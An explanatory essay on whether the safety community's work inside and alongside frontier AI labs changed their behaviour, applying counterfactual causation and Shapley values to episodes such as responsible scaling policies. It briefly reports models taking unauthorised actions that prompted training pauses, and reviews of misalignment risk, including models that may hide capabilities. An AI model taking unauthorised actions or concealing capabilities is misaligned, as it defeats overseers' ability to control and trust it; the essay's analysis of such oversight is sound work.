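# Judging Whether Safety Engagement Changed the Behaviour of Frontier AI Companies

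## The dispute over working with AI companies and the record both sides cite

Safety engagement is the practice of trying to make an AI company safer by cooperating with it, whether by taking a job there, advising it, testing its models or sitting on its board. The companies at issue are the frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most people who do this belong to the safety community, a loose network of researchers, funders, advocates and lab employees focused on severe risks from AI, including human extinction. That community no longer agrees on whether engagement has made the labs safer, made little difference, or helped them build dangerous systems sooner.

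The AI safety community and the labs overlap heavily, so the dispute is largely among people who share a fear of AI but disagree about how to respond. Seven OpenAI employees left in 2021 to start Anthropic. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, links that split to differing views on safety. Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), once sat on OpenAI's board and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The chief executives of all three labs have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

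The most common form of engagement is a job at an AI lab. Some employees do alignment research, which aims to make a model do what its developers intend. Others write the rules for when a model is safe to release, or protect the model's files from theft. Outside testers, such as the nonprofit METR, examine a lab's systems without joining its staff. Advisers comment on a lab's plans. Funders give money to a lab, or to the researchers and testers who work with it. Board members have power, at least formally. OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in autumn 2023 for alleged dishonesty. Employees then threatened to leave, and Altman came back and replaced the board.

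### Reformists and abolitionists

Reformists think safety engagement can make frontier labs acceptably safe, or at least safer than they would otherwise be. Abolitionists want to stop or shun the labs, and think engagement mainly helps them continue.

People in the community also disagree about whether anyone should be racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). One camp regards superintelligence as inevitable, because of market competition, China or the lack of regulation, and would rather its own company or country built it first. The other camp opposes the race and wants binding standards like those for medicines, which can't be sold until independent experts have approved them. A 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. No head of an American frontier lab signed,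 but several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did, which suggests that a person's employer is a poor guide to their opinions.

80,000 Hours makes a cautious reformist case in its guide, which it revised heavily in August 2024 and which gives the recommendation "it's complicated". It argues that safety researchers can often do better work inside the labs, which have the strongest models, the most computing power and much of the relevant information. Some roles aim directly at the worst risks, and a person in one can reduce risk even if the company as a whole is making the world more dangerous. A responsible lab might also set an example that its rivals copy. But 80,000 Hours concedes that the great majority of jobs at these companies mostly speed up the arrival of dangerous systems, and it advises readers to avoid those jobs unless they really trust the leadership. It also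 says that hoping to change a lab's culture "probably shouldn't be a big reason you take a role there". The charity discloses that Karnofsky cofounded its largest funder and that his wife owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

In October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered criticism from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin in a post that Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei described the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows how to build the technology responsibly and thereby raises the bar for the whole industry. By this account, a company has far more influence on other labs when it is at the frontier. A lab that follows the strategy therefore has to keep competing, which abolitionists want it to stop doing.

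Yoshua Bengio (2026) addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. Bengio is one of the founders of deep learning, the technique behind current AI. He wrote that safety efforts at the labs "are not sufficiently slowing a dangerous race", since they sometimes conflict with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected the argument, which he hears from every American lab, that it must win because it alone would use the technology morally. He told those who truly put safety first that "it is time for you to leave frontier AI companies". But he granted that "there are real reasons to continue", above all that insiders have far more information and resources for bringing about change than the public does. Bengio has an interest here too, since he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is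 trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he wrote the essay partly to recruit for it and similar groups.

Other abolitionists try to rebut each of the usual reasons for joining a lab. They accept that labs produce good safety research, but argue that a lab will use whatever it can of that research to make its products more capable. Their usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Many researchers class it as an alignment technique, and it also made chatbots marketable. These abolitionists concede that a worried employee might be able to sound the alarm, but say that labs reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff, that a whistleblower usually gets one chance, and that evidence that terrifies an engineer may not move a legislator. They also argue that to steer a lab from within, a new recruit would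 have to win influence, avoid absorbing the lab's outlook, push against its commercial interests and then survive the backlash. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* adds that a researcher who studies a dangerous capability may inspire colleagues to build it.

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* against Anthropic, the lab with the strongest reputation for caution. It put the statement online the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuse it of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports the Center's supporting charges that Anthropic pitches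 self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, that in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the Center's own newsletter, reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24.

The mention of employees is the part of the statement relevant to engagement. If a reputation for safety helps a lab hire, each respected safety researcher who takes a job there adds to that reputation and makes the next hire easier. But the 1,000 signatories were not all abolitionists. They included the leaders of PauseAI, a campaign to halt frontier development, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. They all endorsed a verdict on one company, and the statement contains no advice to that company's safety staff about whether to stay.

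### People who fit neither label

The resignation that Bengio cites in his essay shows how little people's beliefs about the danger predict where they work. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon complained that OpenAI's staff had not taken in the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them well but felt locked in a race. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged in the days after he resigned.

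Two of Coxon's senior colleagues publicly agreed with much of this but kept their jobs and did not see it as a reason to leave. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and said that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned.

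Shortly before Coxon resigned, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team and took a job at METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton described former colleagues who feel trapped between stopping, which would let less conscientious people take their place, and continuing, which would risk taking part in enormous harm. He hopes that independent checks will change the labs' incentives. Benton is still engaged by the definition above, because testing a lab's systems is a way of cooperating with it.

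The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took a job at Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he put the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and wrote that a wiser world would not let any company build superintelligence with current knowledge. He still thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though with less confidence than he would like, and that his own work could be worth doing even if the company as a whole were harmful.

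Critics can also hold mixed views. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, signed the statement against Anthropic. But in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (posted as So8res, 2026), he admitted he had no confident answer on whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you expect to do it more safely than the competition. He argues that a lab that takes on that responsibility must also do everything in its power to change the circumstances, and that Anthropic has not. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with taking bold stands that required real sacrifice, but also thinks a company can be the best available and still "insufficient to meet the moment".

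### The record

Both sides cite what the labs have done, often the same lab in the same year. Amodei's post listed steps that lost Anthropic money or political favour, including its work on SB 53, a California AI safety law, and strict filters against help with biological weapons. Calvin's list for the same company included deals for $500 billion of computing power and a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Both sides can even cite the same scorecard. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) put OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its work with outside testers, and also recorded that four companies had gradually reversed their bans on military use. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), led with the retreat. The institute is not neutral either, because its founder, Max Tegmark,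 signed the statement against Anthropic.

Both sides rely mostly on four kinds of episode. One involves safety frameworks, which are labs' published policies on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic calls its framework a responsible scaling policy.

| Kind of episode | Examples | Usually cited by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks adopted | Anthropic's policy in 2023, then OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's | Reformists | 80,000 Hours |
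| Commitments dropped | Anthropic's promise to pause unilaterally; bans on military use at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta | Abolitionists | Constantin; Future of Life Institute |
| Staff departures | Senior safety staff at OpenAI in 2024; Coxon in 2026 | Abolitionists | 80,000 Hours; Nolan |
| Delays | Anthropic's delay of its Mythos model; training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic after their models took unauthorised actions | Reformists | Mowshowitz; Nolan |

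### Three questions in one

People who cite one of these episodes as proof that engagement works or fails are usually answering three questions at once: whether the lab's behaviour changed, whether engagement caused the change, and whether the change reduced risk.

A hypothetical lab has always released its models as soon as they were ready. In March it starts holding each new model back for three weeks while outside biologists check whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. A safety researcher on its staff had been asking for such tests for a year. Anyone can confirm from the release dates that the lab's behaviour has changed.

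The release dates don't show who deserves credit for the three weeks of testing, which would look the same from outside whether or not the researcher brought it about. The lab's largest customer, a hospital group, may have threatened in January to cancel its contract unless outsiders tested the models. In that case, the tests would very probably have begun in March even if the researcher had never joined. Or perhaps no customer cared, and management turned the proposal down twice before the researcher persuaded them.

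Whether the tests made anyone safer is a separate question from whether the researcher got them started. The biologists might find that a model gives real help with a pathogen, and the lab might fix the problem before release. But suppose the greater danger comes from the lab's own use of new models, which starts the day training ends and which the biologists never see. If management then uses the test results to raise more money from investors and brings the next model forward by six months, the tests may have added to the danger.

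Many of the claims quoted above address only one of the three questions. 80,000 Hours's statement that Anthropic's framework "seems to have influenced" OpenAI and Google DeepMind is about cause, not about whether the frameworks made anyone safer. The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges is about a change in behaviour, and it could be true even if the company would have dropped far more without its safety staff. Amodei's list is also about behaviour, and he offers the commercial cost of each step as a sign of good faith. Bengio's complaint that safety efforts are not slowing the race enough is about risk, and he could accept every item on Amodei's list without withdrawing the complaint.

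## What it means to say that engagement made a difference

Saying that the researcher made a difference to the three weeks of testing means comparing two histories, one in which the researcher joined the lab and one in which they didn't. Let Y be the outcome in dispute, here the number of weeks the lab holds a new model back for testing. Y(with) is the value of Y if the engagement takes place, Y(without) is its value if it doesn't, and the effect of the engagement is Y(with) − Y(without). Statisticians call both values potential outcomes because either could have happened. In the hypothetical lab, Y(with) is three. If management would have tested for one week anyway, the researcher's effect is two weeks. If the hospital group's threat would have led to the same three weeks, the effect is zero.

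The researcher either joined or didn't, so nobody ever observes both Y(with) and Y(without). Release dates, minutes and interviews can establish Y(with) to the day, but the baseline Y(without), what the lab would have done without the engagement, always has to be estimated. Medical researchers can estimate a baseline by giving a drug to a random half of a thousand patients and using the average outcome in the other half. There are only a handful of frontier labs, and nobody assigns safety researchers to them at random. The labs also copy one another, so even a lab with no safety staff would be a flawed comparison, because engagement at other labs would affect it.

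Estimating the baseline also requires a rule about how much of the past to change. The philosopher David Lewis, whose 1973 theory of causation is still the best known of its kind, proposed one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains it, the rule is to hold the past fixed until just before the event in question, remove the event, and let things run on from there. To judge a safety researcher's effect on a lab, we would therefore imagine the same lab, with the same management and customers, but without the researcher. The rule doesn't allow us to assume that the lab would also have been the sort that doesn't hire such people, and so reckless in other ways. Reformists break the rule when they credit safety staff with every difference between a cautious lab and a careless one, and abolitionists break it when they blame the staff for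 things the lab was already going to build.

### Without what?

The word "without" is ambiguous because one could remove several different things. Suppose again that the lab tests each model for three weeks with its safety staff in place.

If the safety community had never existed, nobody at the lab would have worried about pathogens, no nonprofit would know how to run the tests, and no funder would have paid anyone to develop them. The lab might not have tested at all, in which case the effect is three weeks. But this baseline also removes critics and campaigners who never engaged with a lab, so some of the three weeks is due to them rather than to engagement.

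If one researcher were absent, a colleague or the next applicant might well make the same proposal (this is called replacement). The researcher may therefore have brought the proposal forward by only a few days, or made no difference.

Another possible comparison is with a world where the same people have the same concerns but work outside the lab, writing articles and briefing legislators. Suppose the lab actually tested for three weeks. If the outsiders would have won a law requiring five weeks of testing, engagement shortened testing by two weeks. If the lab would have ignored them and tested for one week, engagement lengthened testing by two weeks.

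All of these can be correct at once because they answer different questions. Amodei's "race to the top" argument compares the present with a frontier that has no safety-minded company, which is close to removing the whole community. Benton's former colleagues fear that less conscientious people would replace them, so they are considering one job at a time. Bengio wants safety staff to leave and keep working on the problem elsewhere, so his essay compares having them inside the labs with having the same people outside. A reformist who says the labs would be far worse without safety people and an abolitionist who replies that those people would do more good elsewhere may therefore both be right. They can agree about everything the labs have done and about most of what the labs would have done otherwise.

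An argument about engagement can go wrong by switching baselines partway through. A researcher who defends a particular job by pointing to everything the safety community has achieved is claiming the community's effect as a personal one. An abolitionist who holds each employee responsible for all of the danger a lab creates makes the same mistake. If a hundred researchers are each easy to replace, each has an effect near zero, but the community's effect may still be three weeks, so it can't be calculated by adding up the individual effects.

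### The but-for test

Lawyers and philosophers usually use a cruder test than counting weeks. Under the but-for test, something is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, traces the idea to David Hume in 1748 and calls it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases, where courts decide whether someone's act led to an injury. If Y can only be 1 (the lab tests) or 0 (it doesn't), the but-for test is the same subtraction as before, and something passes as a cause when the result is 1.

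Lewis described a cause as "something that makes a difference". He later loosened the definition to allow for chance, so that one event depends on another if it would have been much less likely without it. The looser version suits frontier labs better because hardly anyone can show that a lab would certainly have refused to test without a researcher's engagement, but someone might show that the researcher raised the probability of testing from 30 to 80 percent.

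Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell University, uses a forest fire to illustrate the first problem. Lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have burned the forest down. There would still have been a fire if either had been absent, so by the but-for test neither is a cause and the fire seems to have none. This is overdetermination, where several causes are present and fewer would have been enough. Lewis thought that people have no clear judgement about such cases and that the cases make poor tests of a theory. But anyone judging a lab that heard the same demand from three sources in one year still has to deal with such a case. Mowshowitz writes that other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of the costly steps on Amodei's list, partly in ways the public couldn't see.

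The other problem is preemption. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Suzy broke the bottle, even though Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later without hers. Now suppose that the lab's researcher persuades management in March, and that the hospital group's ultimatum was going to arrive in April. Like Suzy, the researcher caused the outcome. Emails and minutes could show beyond doubt that management acted on the researcher's memo, even though the tests would have begun a month later without it. So evidence about how a decision was made, which is what insiders' recollections mostly contain, can identify the cause without showing how much difference it made.

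Lewis tried to repair the but-for idea by tracing chains of dependence from cause to effect. This works when the backup cause stops before it can act, as when a second assassin sees the first one fire and lowers the gun. It fails in Billy's case because his rock is already in the air. In 2000 Lewis moved to a theory of influence, in which whether, when and how one event happens depends on whether, when and how another does. If Suzy throws a little earlier, the bottle breaks a little earlier, but small changes to Billy's throw don't affect the breaking.

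The theory is useful for record-keeping, although critics complain that as philosophy it produces far too many causes. It gives a reason to record when a lab adopted outside testing, for how long, and with what power to stop a release, because a researcher may have changed these details without changing whether the lab adopted testing at all. The researcher should then get credit only for the details that changed. The encyclopedia takes an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in which rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. By common sense, the rain caused the delay but not the fire. Similarly, a researcher who only brought the tests forward by a month should get credit for the extra month of testing, not for the lab's decision to test.

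### Looser tests

Legal scholars handle overdetermination with the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Something is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions, all actually present, that was enough for the outcome but would not have been enough without it. The match passes because it was enough on its own. Halpern credits the test to H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré and its detailed development to Richard Wright, and *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) traces its roots to the philosophers John Stuart Mill and J. L. Mackie. Halpern objects that the test lacks a clear definition of "sufficient".

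Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl instead describe a situation as a set of variables linked by equations, and let the investigator change some of the other variables before applying the but-for test. If lightning hadn't struck, the fire would have depended on the match, so the match is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the lightning. Restrictions on which changes are allowed prevent Billy from also counting as a cause.

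There is still no agreed definition of actual causation. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, counts dozens of variations on Pearl's approach and says that checking definitions against intuitions about stock examples can't produce a consensus. He adds twelve new definitions and recommends one. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, says the hardest factors to classify are those that are neither necessary nor sufficient by themselves. The actions of people who work inside a frontier lab are very often factors of this kind.

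In each of two hypothetical cases, a lab starts letting outsiders test its models after pressure from regulators, its own safety staff and public critics.

In example (a), any two of the regulators, the staff and the critics would have been enough. Removing any one of them would not have changed the outcome, so by the but-for test each contributed nothing. By the NESS test each is a cause, because each is a necessary part of some sufficient pair. A later version of Halpern's definition, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses, allows an investigator to hold the other factors fixed only at their actual values. Under that rule, no single party is a cause in example (a), but any two together are.

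In example (b), testing requires regulators plus either staff who know how to design the tests or critics who make refusal embarrassing. Without the regulators there would be no testing, so they score 1. The staff and the critics each score 0, because testing would still happen if either one were missing. The NESS test again counts all three as causes, which seems fair, but a yes-or-no test can't show that the regulators mattered more.

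### Sharing out the credit

Economists have a tool for this from the theory of cooperative games, the Shapley value, named after Lloyd Shapley. Imagine the parties arriving one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, credit each party with whatever its arrival adds to what the earlier arrivals could achieve. A party's Shapley value is the average of those additions over all the orders. In symbols, with n parties and v(S) for the value that a group S would achieve on its own, party i receives

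Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves i out. The fraction is just the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Three parties can arrive in six orders. If testing is worth 1 and no testing is worth 0, the party whose arrival leads the lab to test gets all the credit in each order.

| Order of arrival | Who tips the lab in (a), any two suffice | Who tips the lab in (b), regulators plus one |
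|---|---|---|
| Regulators, staff, critics | Staff | Staff |
| Regulators, critics, staff | Critics | Critics |
| Staff, regulators, critics | Regulators | Regulators |
| Staff, critics, regulators | Critics | Regulators |
| Critics, regulators, staff | Regulators | Regulators |
| Critics, staff, regulators | Staff | Regulators |

In (a), each party tips the lab's decision in two of the six orders, so each gets a share of 1/3, whereas the but-for test gave all of them zero. In (b), the regulators tip it in four orders and the other two parties in one each, so the shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

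The shares add up to the whole, but they depend on which example describes the real lab. Someone who believes (a) will credit the staff with twice as much as someone who believes (b), even if both calculate correctly. Halpern remarks that disagreements about causes "often boil down to disagreements about the causal model", and calculating the shares can't settle which model is right. Calculating them also requires more knowledge than the but-for test, because three parties can be present or absent in eight combinations and we can observe what happened in only one.

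Each party's credit also depends on how one counts the parties. If the safety staff in example (b) are counted as a research team and a policy team, either of which could have done the job alongside the regulators, there are four parties. The regulators' share rises to 3/4 and each of the others gets 1/12, so the critics' credit falls by half although the lab, the critics and the pressure haven't changed. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, finds the same effect in an imaginary Indian vaccination drive. A charity that sends reminders gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government is counted as one party, and for about 45,000 if it is counted as ten agencies.

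### The argument among effective altruists

Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can, had long measured a person's impact by the but-for method, as the value of the world with that person in it minus its value without them. Nuño Sempere argued to them that Shapley values are a better measure. For example, Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each invented calculus at about the same time, and either would have done so without the other. The but-for method gives both men an impact of zero, while Shapley values give each of them half the credit.

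The but-for method can also count the same good twice. In another of Sempere's examples, Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to give away. One project costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good, while two smaller projects cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If Alice and Bob fund the big project together, each can claim credit for all 15 units, for a total of 30. So if each cares only about personal but-for impact, they choose the big project, even though the two small ones would have produced 20 units. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the big project and 10 each for the small ones, so choosing by Shapley value leads them to fund the small projects. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, a later post in the same debate, calls the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to think about counterfactual value when people cooperate.

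Critics have disputed the use of Shapley values to choose between projects. Suppose Bob has already sent $1,000 to a big project and can't get it back. Alice can either complete that project and produce 15 units or fund a small one and produce 10. Applied mechanically, Shapley values still rank the small project higher. In another example, a donor has $5,000 to give to one of two charities. The first will save three lives, but there is a 99.9 percent chance that someone else will fund it anyway, and it has no use for more money. The second will save one life and has no other donor. A naive Shapley calculation favours the first charity, because half the credit for three lives is more than full credit for one, even though the gift would save an expected 0.003 lives there and one life at the second.

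These objections lead to a common view that people can use Shapley shares to divide up praise afterwards but not to decide what to do next. The view is right for a safety researcher in example (a) who is thinking of quitting along with the rest of the safety staff, if the regulators and the critics are certain to keep up their pressure. The testing will then survive, and the staff's 1/3 share of the credit for it is no reason to stay.

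It is less right when the others might not act. Suppose each of the other two parties keeps up the pressure with probability p, independently. The staff matter only if exactly one of them does, which has probability 2p(1 − p). That is 0.18 if p is 0.9, and 0.5 if p is 0.5. The average over all values of p between 0 and 1 is exactly 1/3, which is the Shapley share. In example (b), the staff matter only if the regulators act and the critics don't. That has probability p(1 − p), which averages to 1/6, again equal to the Shapley share. So the Shapley share is also a forecast of but-for impact for someone who has no idea how reliable the others are, but anyone who has some idea should use it to estimate p instead.

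Shapley values are also useful before anyone has committed. Sempere imagines twenty people who can each be an indispensable part of a project worth 100 units of good, or can each do something alone worth 10. Each can truthfully say that the whole 100 depends on them, so all twenty join and produce 100 units instead of the 200 they could have produced separately. Each person's but-for calculation is correct, since a lone defector would destroy 100 units to make 10, but the twenty needed to decide as a group. They would then have counted as one party, and for one party the Shapley value equals but-for impact. Deciding as a group is probably the best advice for the staff in example (a) too, because one party can leave without consequence, but the testing ends if two of the three reason that way in the same month.

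Even Sempere's critics allow that Shapley values may help in judging a track record, and the dispute over safety engagement is partly about track records. One clear advantage of the method is that it makes it harder to judge benefit and harm by different standards. Sempere supposes that ten people each copy and release GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and that the first release does all the damage. Under the but-for test, none of the ten did any harm, because the other nine would have done it anyway, whereas Shapley values assign each of them a tenth of the harm. A lab employee who says that someone else would have built the dangerous system is using the but-for test, and on the same test a safety researcher with several equally good rivals for the job can claim no benefit. Shapley values would give the researcher some credit, as in example (b), where Sempere's figures for one vacancy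 and two idle applicants are two thirds for the employer and a sixth for each applicant. An abolitionist who uses Shapley values to assign blame for harm must also use them to assign credit for safeguards.

### From practices to risk

So far the outcome has been whether a lab adopts a practice. Judging the effect on risk requires a separate comparison with the risk there would have been without engagement. Suppose engagement raises the chance that a lab adopts a test from 50 to 80 percent, and the test cuts the chance of a serious accident from 2 percent to 1. Engagement then lowers the risk by 0.3 percentage points through the test. If the researcher's reputation also helps the lab recruit engineers, and this raises the risk by 0.5 points, engagement increases the risk by 0.2 points overall, even though it made the lab more likely to adopt the test.

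One event may also cause a second, and the second a third, without the first causing the third. In an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Douglas Ehring, Jones throws potassium salts into a fire, which turns the flame purple, and the purple flame ignites something nearby. The salts did not cause the ignition, because a yellow flame would have done the same. Similarly, a safety team might persuade a lab to have outsiders run a test that its own staff were going to run. The outsiders find a dangerous flaw and the lab fixes it. If the lab's own staff would have found the flaw too, the team changed who found it but did not cause the fix.

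A company's risk can be low mainly for reasons other than its safety practices, as one of METR's reviews of Anthropic suggests. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its own models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed its section on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or alignment training, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review is limited evidence, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, called their own review "relatively lightweight", and had agreed that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic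 redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing their work.

Halpern discusses a similar puzzle from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. An assassin decides at the last minute not to poison the victim's coffee. A bodyguard, who doesn't know this, has put an antidote in it. The victim lives. As in the forest fire, either the missing poison or the antidote was enough for this outcome, yet most people say that the bodyguard didn't save anyone. Halpern explains that people judge causes against what is normal, and coffee normally contains no poison. In METR's account, Anthropic's safeguards were roughly the antidote, and the models' limited capabilities were the missing poison. A reformist therefore can't cite the low risk in mid-2026 as a result of the safety staff's work, even if the staff were responsible for every safeguard.

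An abolitionist cannot conclude that the safeguards were worthless either, because nobody was certain that the danger was absent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and it separates its claims about what the models can do from its claims about whether its precautions would hold. The claims about precautions get weaker as the danger gets worse. The report calls catastrophic harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about likely to be mitigated, but for misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive it says only "somewhat likely".

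In a darker version of the coffee story, also Hitchcock's, an assistant bodyguard puts the antidote in first. A friend then adds the poison so that the assistant can look like a hero. The antidote works, but the friend would never have added the poison without it. Abolitionists who think safety work gives labs the confidence to build more dangerous models are describing something similar, without the conspiracy. Whether they are right depends on what the labs would have built without safety work, and METR's finding about risk on one date has no bearing on that.

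Any claim about a safeguard's effect on risk needs a date, because model capabilities are changing. In November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the danger from AI that speeds up AI research, after seeing a private version of the report and much other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. As models become more capable, any remaining safety depends less on their limits and more on safeguards. A safeguard that staff put in place in 2024 could therefore have had almost no effect on risk by July 2026 and a large one a year later.

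## What the companies would have done about safety anyway

Reformists often cite safety frameworks as a change that engagement brought about. Frameworks are also a good case for testing ways to estimate what the companies would have published without the safety community, because dated documents from the companies and their advisers show who published what and when. People make this estimate in four ways, each of which depends on assumptions that can fail. They ask what would have been profitable, who else would have done the work, what other companies did, or how much later the same thing would have happened.

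### How safety frameworks spread

The idea of a responsible scaling policy came from METR, which took that name in December 2023 when it left the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where it had started as ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a policy that specifies which AI capabilities a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models or making them more capable. METR credited the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with much of the content and thanked Holden Karnofsky for help with the framing. It hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry, since a developer would stop only if tests found something dangerous. METR did not expect voluntary promises to be enough, and saw them as practice for regulation.

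Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its own explanation. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that ARC Evals had originated the broader framework, which "inspired our approach". In the policy itself, Anthropic (2023) thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice, but also cited emerging government proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States. This is good evidence of influence, because the company that took the advice acknowledged it on the day it adopted the policy. But people tend to be generous in acknowledgements, and we can't tell from these what Anthropic would have done without the advice.

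Anthropic had been planning something similar for at least six months. In *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023), the company said it would soon commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability threshold only if it could meet safety standards. It also planned to let an independent organisation evaluate its models. It is fairly safe to infer that this plan became the September policy. ARC Evals may already have been advising Anthropic in March, in which case engagement helped shape the plan itself.

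In September 2023 the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before a summit at Bletchley Park. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, a press release of 27 October, named six that had done so, including Meta. The request covered nine areas, and the first listed in the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) is "responsible capability scaling". The government meant nearly the same thing by this as METR did, that a company should decide in advance which risks to monitor and what level of dangerous capability would make it slow down or pause. The resemblance is probably not a coincidence, since the government's Frontier AI Taskforce had put Christiano on its advisory board, and *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, by the British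 trade association techUK, names ARC Evals among the taskforce's first partners.

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British request, is ambiguous about why the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic praises the government for advocating such policies, calls them key to managing risk, and says it would like every frontier developer to adopt one. It then writes, "This motivated the publication of our Responsible Scaling Policy". If "this" means the government's advocacy, British officials were one cause of the policy. It could also mean Anthropic's own belief in such policies, or its wish for other developers to adopt them, in which case Anthropic published partly to influence its rivals.

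OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, according to the dated list of forum posts in *Responsible Scaling Policies*. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Later that month, sixteen companies promised to adopt frameworks by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) identifies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the three signatories that already had detailed frameworks.

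These dates are documented, but the idea that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were following Anthropic is an inference from the order of events and the similarity of the documents. The same order could have arisen if each company had been responding to its own safety staff, to the British request, or to the promises they had all made to the White House in July 2023.

### What would have paid

One possible baseline is what a company with no interest in severe risks would do to make money. It would still do a lot of safety work. Customers don't want a model that invents facts or deletes their files. The company would train its chatbot to refuse to write malware for criminals, because doing so attracts lawsuits and new laws. It would also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copied them would get an expensive product for free. In 2023 Anthropic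 promised to guard its weights as "core intellectual property", although it did not believe that merely possessing its current models posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, add that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and talented staff, and that a company which acts early gets more say in later regulation.

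Other precautions cost a lot and earn little, such as pausing training, holding back a finished model, or paying for security that could stop a foreign intelligence service. A company's interest in preventing a disaster is also limited, because it can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a disaster would cost the public $1 trillion and destroy a lab worth $100 billion, and a $2 billion safeguard would make it one percentage point less likely. The safeguard is worth $10 billion to the public but only $1 billion to the lab, so a lab that cares only about money won't buy it. The lab would buy it if it cut the risk by three points. *When is AI safety research harmful* argues more generally that self-interested developers will accept more risk than is best for society, but only up to a limit.

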